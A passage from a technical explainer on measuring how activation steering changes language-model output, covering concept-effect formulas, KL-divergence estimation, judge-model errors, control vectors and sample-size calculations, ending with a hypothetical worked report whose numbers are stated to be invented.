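Without all three, the refusal result is ambiguous. Later layers may have cancelled the push while the model was writing. Or the push may have reached the output and raised the odds of refusing where the model would have refused anyway, or where it was so unlikely to refuse that the increase made no difference.

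## How to measure the effect of a concept on generated text

Before researchers can compare an internal shift or a token-level readout with generated text, they have to define the effect on the text. Let $P$ be a model without steering, $Q$ the same model with it, $D$ a set of prompts and $s(y)$ a score for a whole completion $y$. The concept effect is the expected difference in score:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q(\cdot \mid x)}[s(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}[s(y)]\,\Big]$$

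If $s(y)$ is 1 when the story mentions the sea and 0 otherwise, $\tau$ is the change in the share of stories that mention the sea.

The value of $\tau$ depends on every part of the formula, so researchers need to report all the parts. If the concept is the sea, prompts for holiday stories will probably give a larger effect than questions about tax law. Greedy decoding can hide a shift completely or turn it into a reversal. Comparing steering towards the sea with steering away from it usually gives a larger difference than comparing either with no steering. Strictly, $\tau$ is the effect of adding a vector, which may change other things besides the concept, so researchers need controls to separate the concept's effect from those other changes.

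### How next-token changes produce the effect

The effect on the next token is the special case in which the score depends only on the first token. In a longer completion, what matters is where each token leads. Let $V(y_{\le t})$ be the average score if the unsteered model finished the text from that point. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, use this quantity to design more precise estimates. It also gives an exact breakdown of the effect for a single prompt:

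$$\tau_x = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim Q}\Big[\sum_a \big(Q(a \mid x, y_{<t}) - P(a \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\, V(y_{<t}\,a)\Big]$$

$a$ runs over the possible next tokens. The formula comes from tracking $V$ along a steered completion. $V$ starts at the unsteered model's average score and ends at the score of the finished text. If each token came from $P$, $V$ would stay the same on average, so any average change comes from the difference between $Q$ and $P$.

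Suppose steering raises the probability of "beach" from 10% to 20% and lowers that of "park" by the same amount. If 90% of stories mention the sea after "beach" and 10% do after "park", this position adds 8 percentage points to steering's effect on how often stories mention the sea. Shifting the same amount of probability from "big" to "large" adds nothing if stories mention the sea equally often after either word. A token-level readout shows the change in each token's probability, but not how the choice of token affects the rest of the story.

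### Scoring sampled completions

The most direct way to estimate the effect is to generate completions with and without steering, score them, and subtract the average score without steering from the average with it. This estimate is unbiased for any score. However, it takes a lot of compute, because each data point requires a full completion and often a call to a judge model, and it works badly for rare outcomes. If an outcome occurs in 0.1% of completions, estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 20% takes about 25,000 completions.

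When the score is the number of times a word appears, researchers can add up the word's probability at every position of the sampled text, which the model has already computed, instead of counting the word. If a word has a probability of 0.4% at each of 300 tokens, its count averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1.1, but its probabilities always add up to 1.2.

Re and colleagues extend this to phrases by computing, at each position, the probability that the phrase starts there and is completed. They tested the method on 4,000 texts from GPT-2. The relative standard error was at most 20% for 80% of the phrases, compared with 11% of the phrases when they counted occurrences. Their method takes extra computation, but among the 3,700 phrases whose estimates were precise enough to compare, the median phrase needed only about 1.2% of the computation that counting would have required for the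 same precision.

Summing next-token probabilities along a model's own text thus uses token-level measurements to estimate a completion-level quantity. This quantity is the average number of mentions, not the share of completions with at least one. A judge's score can't be estimated this way. The nearest equivalent is to train a predictor of $V$. When Re and colleagues did this for a readability score, the variance fell by only about 12% compared with an existing method.

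### The likelihood of fixed responses

Researchers can avoid both generation and judging by preparing two responses, one with the concept and one without, and measuring how an intervention changes their relative likelihood. Each response takes one pass through the model. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, use such pairs to find which attention heads carry a concept that is spread over a long response. Their method, generative causal mediation, has five steps:

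1. Write pairs of prompts that differ minimally, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse" before the same question.
2. Have the model answer both, giving an original response $r_o$ and a contrasting response $r_c$.
3. Run the model on the original prompt $x_o$, but replace the output of one head $Z$ with its output $z_c$ on the contrasting prompt.
4. Compare the log-probabilities of the two whole responses:

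$$\text{IE}(Z) = \log p(r_c \mid x_o, Z \leftarrow z_c) - \log p(r_o \mid x_o, Z \leftarrow z_c)$$

5. Average this over the pairs, rank the heads and steer only the highest-ranked ones.

A complete measure of a head's effect would subtract a baseline, the same difference measured without the replacement. This baseline is the same for every head, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. Testing heads one at a time is slow, but attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation, estimates the effects of all heads with two forward passes and one backward pass.

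The researchers tested three tasks on three models of 10.7 to 14 billion parameters, with 50 pairs of prompts per task.

| Task | Original prompt | Contrasting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Causing refusal | How to plant a flower | How to plant a bomb |
| Reducing sycophancy | Critique a haiku the user loves | Critique a haiku the user hates |
| Switching to verse | Answer in prose | Answer in verse |

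Steering counted as successful only if a judge model gave the response full marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. The average success rate was 40% for heads chosen by replacement or by its approximation, 34% for heads chosen by linear probes, and 27% for random heads. A variant that switched heads off instead of replacing their output did no better than random, at 26%. These averages cover models, tasks, steering methods, and 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads. The best settings reached at least 80% while steering no more than 5% of the heads, except for refusal in one model.

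The reported p-values (below 0.001) overstate the certainty of these comparisons. Their calculation assumes that the 3,240 matched settings are independent observations, but they all reuse the same three models and 50 prompts per task.

The sycophancy results also show why random controls and new prompts matter. Steering a random 3% of heads was enough for 100% success on the haikus, so high success there was not specific to the selected heads. It also poorly predicted success on prompts in which experts shared opinions, where steering worked only 10% to 30% of the time, even with the best choice of heads. Refusal and verse transferred better, with success rates of 40% to 80% and 20% to 80%, respectively.

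Using the likelihood of fixed responses to estimate $\tau$ introduces another bias. A steered model may write verse that looks nothing like the prepared poem, which the method does not count. The poem may also become far more likely relative to the prose but remain too improbable for the model to write anything like it. The measure is better suited to choosing where to intervene than to reporting how much the text changed.

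### Divergence along sampled text

KL divergence limits how large a concept effect can be, so it is worth estimating precisely.

The standard estimate samples completions from the steered model and averages the log-ratio of the steered and unsteered models' probabilities for each whole text. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) explains that this needs only one extra forward pass per completion. But the estimate is noisy and can be negative, although the true KL divergence can't. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) replaces each token's log-ratio with the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. By the chain rule, this doesn't change the estimate's expected value.

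In the earlier example of a word whose probability rises from 0.1% to 0.4% at every token, the log-ratio of a 300-token completion averages 0.77 nats with a standard deviation of 1.5. The exact per-token divergences add up to 0.77 in every completion. Using them reduces the standard deviation less on real text. Amini and colleagues compared a GPT-2 model before and after training it to write positive film reviews. The divergence was 6.76 nats, and with one completion per prompt, summing the exact per-token divergences reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11. A correction that is common in reinforcement-learning software increased the standard deviation to 2.54, because it gave very large weights to a few texts that the trained model rarely writes.

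Amini and colleagues also stated that their estimate never has a higher variance than the standard one. Re and colleagues show that its variance is sometimes higher. With some pairs of models, a high log-ratio early in a text tends to lead to contexts where the two models agree. This cancellation lowers the variance of the standard estimate, but the exact per-token averages remove it. In their tests, the standard estimate was better for 1.5% of 4,096 prompts overall and for 12% of prompts with one pair of models.

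The gain was largest when the two models were close. For consecutive versions of Gemma-2 during training, using the exact method was equivalent to taking 9 to 17 times as many samples. That should make it useful for weak steering, although Re and colleagues did not test steering vectors.

*Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that for very small changes, the divergence in either direction is about half the variance of the log-ratio. If the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the divergence is about 0.02 nats. This approximation takes even less computation because researchers can score texts they already have from the unsteered model. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses the same relation to compare models on a fixed set of prompts and responses.

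### Resampling to locate the effect

Researchers use resampling to find forking tokens, and they can also use it to find where in a text a steering effect arises. They cut off a steered completion at several points and have the unsteered model continue it many times from each one. The share of continuations with the concept estimates $V$ at that point.

With 20 stopping points and 64 continuations at each, one completion requires 1,280 continuations. Even then, the difference between two neighbouring stopping points has a standard error of about 9 percentage points when the share is near 50%. The method can find a decisive token, but sampling noise would hide a gradual rise of one percentage point per position. The largest observed jump also tends to be an overestimate, so researchers should measure it again with new samples.

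Researchers also need to select completions at random from both the steered and unsteered conditions. $V$ must reach 1 by the end of any completion that mentions the sea, with or without steering, so looking only at successful steered completions would always show a rise. Researchers also need to say whether they kept the steered cache.

### Scoring the concept and the rest of the text together

A model that answers every question with "sea sea sea" would have a perfect concept score. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, therefore have a judge model rate each steered response from 0 to 2 on three things: how well it incorporates the concept ($c$), how well it relates to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). They combine the ratings with the harmonic mean:

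$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The result is zero if any rating is zero. A response rated 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

AxBench covers 500 concepts in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. For each concept, it samples 10 instructions and generates responses of up to 128 tokens at 14 steering strengths. It uses five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reports the score on the other five. Without this split, picking the best of 14 noisy averages would inflate the score.

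They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text, measured by how often it ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Vector trained for both detection and steering | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
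| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break internal states into separate features. Prompting had the highest steering score, followed by three kinds of fine-tuning, which scored 0.615 to 0.741. The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the probe steered less than half as well. This is further evidence that a direction can predict a concept without being a good way to change it.

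Stronger steering always lowered the instruction score. At later layers, the concept score mostly rose with strength, but at earlier layers it rose and then fell. Comparing methods at a single strength could therefore make almost any method look better or worse than another. The concepts came from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features, and many of these labels describe particular tokens, so the methods might rank differently on broader concepts.

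The harmonic mean works well for ranking methods but is less useful for estimating a concept's effect, because a low score could mean that the concept never appeared or that the model ignored the instruction. The concept score should be the main outcome, with the other two scores reported beside it as measures of damage.

### Damage on unrelated prompts

A precise vector should change text where the concept is relevant and leave other text alone. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, test this for vectors that replace one word with another, such as "treasury" with "bank". They build each vector from word-guessing prompts. The clues "money, finance, teller, account" point to "bank", and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" point to "treasury". They then have the model complete three kinds of sentence:

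- Same-concept sentences already call for "bank", such as one about depositing a paycheck.
- Related sentences call for "treasury", such as one about where the government moved public reserves.
- Unrelated sentences call for something else, such as "clinic".

The test used 50 sentences of each kind for each of 15 target words. A judge rated the shift towards the target on a scale from 0 to 2, and the researchers measured damage as the rise in the completion's perplexity. As a control, they built a simpler vector from the words' starting vectors, rescaled it to the same length and applied it at the same layer. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

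| Sentence | Shift, word-guessing vector | Shift, control vector | Perplexity rise, word-guessing vector | Perplexity rise, control vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 1.28 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 2.17 |
| Related | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 1.71 |
| Unrelated | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.42 |

The two vectors had the same length, so length can't explain the difference in their effects. The control vector moved unrelated text towards the target about as much as related text, and it damaged the text in every group far more than the other vector did. The related sentences are the most informative, because the same-concept sentences already make the target word likely and Wang and colleagues give no scores for unsteered text in this experiment.

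Unsteered scores are available for refusal, and subtracting them changes how the two steering vectors compare. On harmful requests, the unsteered model had a refusal score of 0.46. A vector built from multiple-choice answers raised it to 1.36, an effect of 0.90, and one built from word clues raised it to 1.66, an effect of 1.20. On harmless requests, such as drafting a resignation letter, the unsteered score was 0.08. The multiple-choice vector raised it to 0.58, an effect of 0.50, and the word-clue vector raised it to 0.28, an effect of 0.20. The multiple-choice vector therefore had three-quarters of the word-clue vector's effect on harmful requests, but two and a half times its effect on harmless ones.

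Perplexity can miss some damage. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a model stuck in a loop may have low perplexity. Fluency ratings and the share of answers that never end would detect the looping.

### Controls

Researchers should measure general disruption with several random vectors of the same length as the concept vector, because a single one could have an unusual effect by chance. Equally long vectors can disrupt the output to different degrees, so it also helps to include random vectors that cause the same KL divergence in the output as the concept vector.

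Steering in both directions separates the concept from general disruption in another way. If $\bar{s}_+$, $\bar{s}_0$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average scores when steering towards the concept, not at all and away from it, then

$$\text{directional part} = \frac{\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-}{2}, \qquad \text{common part} = \frac{\bar{s}_+ + \bar{s}_-}{2} - \bar{s}_0$$

In Raj's written tests, hallucination had a directional part of about zero and a common part of 0.22, while sycophancy had a directional part of 0.71 and a common part of −0.23. A common part doesn't always mean damage, because a score near the top of its scale has less room to rise than to fall.

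Researchers should also score the steered text for a concept they did not steer, and steer with the vector of an unrelated concept. If a sea vector increases mentions of mountains as much as mentions of the sea, it may make descriptions of landscape in general more likely. They should test several steering strengths, chosen in advance or on separate prompts, because the effect may appear only above a threshold or reverse at high strengths.

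All these comparisons can share one baseline set of unsteered completions. Researchers should generate and score the baseline once, mixed in with the steered completions so that the judge can't tell which are which. Scoring it again for each comparison would let random variation in the judge look like a difference between vectors. Any error in the baseline affects every comparison, so it should be larger than each steered set. With $k$ steered sets of equal size, the most efficient baseline is about $\sqrt{k}$ times as large as each of them.

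Some judges compare two responses instead of scoring one. In the refusal and sycophancy tasks of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, the judge rated whether the steered response was more hesitant or more critical than the original. Such a judge needs its own baseline, which researchers can get by having it compare two unsteered responses.

### Errors in the judge

A judge model's verdict can depend on how researchers ask for it. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give an example in which Gemma-3-12B compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the question was whether they were similar. (The answers are compatible if "similar" requires more than a 3, but a researcher using only one format wouldn't know where that threshold lies.)

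Feldhus and colleagues looked for the cause inside five open models by tracing which connections between components affected a rating from 1 to 5 and which affected a label, such as yes or no, for the same text. The two sets of connections shared components in the middle and later layers, followed by separate components for each format. When Gemma-3-12B judged grammar, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed served both formats, 9 served only the rating, and 5 served only the label.

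The researchers then switched off the shared components. The models' ability to judge collapsed, but in all five models except Gemma-3-12B, scores on knowledge tests fell no more than when the researchers switched off an equal number of random components. The researchers conclude that the models compute a fairly stable judgement, which becomes inconsistent when the models convert it into a particular format.

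If so, researchers should use one format throughout an experiment. Where they have access to the judge's probabilities, they can also use the expected rating, as Feldhus and colleagues do when tracing the components:

$$\text{expected rating} = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \cdot p(r)$$

If a judge assigns 60% probability to a rating of 3 and 40% to a 4, its expected rating is 3.4, but its most likely rating is 3. Cut-offs discard even more information. In the mediation study, only a 5 out of 5 counted as success, so a response that moved from 2 to 4 counted as no change.

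A consistent judge can still be wrong. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that their judge's labels matched a human's on 82% to 95% of responses, depending on the question, and on 87% on average. If a judge is right 87% of the time, both for texts with the concept and for texts without it, then any difference it measures in the share of texts with the concept will be $0.87 + 0.87 - 1 = 0.74$ times the true difference. A true rise from 30% to 40% would be measured as a rise from 35.2% to 42.6%.

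The larger danger is that steering changes the judge's error rate. If steered stories become more poetic without mentioning the sea more often, and the judge's false alarms rise from 13% to 23%, the measured rate of sea mentions will rise by 7 points even though the true rate hasn't changed. Researchers therefore need human labels for both steered and unsteered text, because a single overall accuracy could hide the difference in error rates.

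### How many completions an experiment needs

Suppose an experiment should detect a rise from 30% to 40% with 80% power, meaning that it has an 80% chance of finding the difference when it exists. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent completions per condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{(0.4 - 0.3)^2} \approx 353$$

With the 87% judge, the difference to detect is smaller and the number rises to about 677.

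Completions of the same prompt are not independent, because some prompts lead to the concept much more often than others. If each prompt has $m$ completions and their scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of completions grows by a factor of $1 + (m - 1)\rho$, as it does with correlated scores within a text. With 32 completions per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 7.2, so the experiment needs about 2,540 completions per condition, or 80 prompts.

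| Completions per prompt | Factor | Completions per condition | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 353 | 353 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 565 | 142 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 848 | 106 |
| 32 | 7.2 | 2,540 | 80 |

Adding completions per prompt helps much less than adding prompts. Even with unlimited completions per prompt, the experiment would need 71 prompts. The study of steering strength that generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts had 384 completions per condition, but at this correlation they provide only as much information as about 53 independent completions. That is enough to show the shape of a large effect, but not to detect a difference of 10 points.

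The calculation assumes different prompts in each condition. Using the same prompts in both is more efficient, because much of the variation between prompts cancels. If the prompts' average scores with and without steering have a correlation of 0.8, the factor falls from 7.2 to about 2.1, and 23 prompts would be enough. Researchers rarely know this correlation in advance, so a small pilot is useful for estimating it.

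### A worked report

A hypothetical experiment tests whether a "sea" vector changes the short stories an open model writes. In every condition, the researchers use the same 80 prompts, none of which mentions the sea, and generate 32 completions of 300 tokens per prompt, sampling from the full distribution. They split the completions in the random condition among 20 random directions. All the numbers in this table are invented.

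| Measurement | No steering | Towards the sea | Away from the sea | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the push at layer 12, relative to a typical state | 0% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Change in projection on the sea direction at layer 24, in standard deviations | 0 | +0.6 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Probability that the next token is a sea word, averaged over the unsteered stories | 0.12% | 0.16% | 0.09% | 0.12% |
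| KL divergence per story, in nats | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Stories that mention the sea, according to the judge | 30% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Difference from no steering, in points (95% interval) | – | 10 (6 to 14) | −6 (−10 to −2) | 1 (−3 to 5) |
| Stories that mention mountains | 12% | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| Fluent stories that follow the prompt | 96% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

The push is still present at a later layer, in the intended direction. At a typical token, it raises the probability of a sea word by 0.04 percentage points, which would be too small to see on most plots. Over whole stories, it raises how often the sea appears by 10 percentage points. Pushes in random directions change the distribution of stories slightly more, as measured by KL divergence, but barely change how often the sea appears. The directional part of the 10-point effect is 8 points, and the common part is 2.

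The token probabilities make it plausible that the effect accumulates over many tokens. If sea words appeared independently at the measured rates, 30% of unsteered stories and 38% of steered stories would contain at least one. This is only a rough check, because the rates differ between prompts and the steered model writes different text. To rule out the possibility that a few tokens determine whether a story mentions the sea, the researchers would have to resample from within individual stories.

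Suppose people also label 200 stories steered towards the sea and 200 unsteered ones. The judge is correct for about 87% of the stories with the sea and about 87% of those without it, which would put the true effect at about 13.5 points. But with only 200 labels per condition, the judge's false-alarm rate could still be 8 points higher for steered stories, which alone would account for about half of the 10-point difference. Labelling 800 stories per condition would halve this uncertainty.
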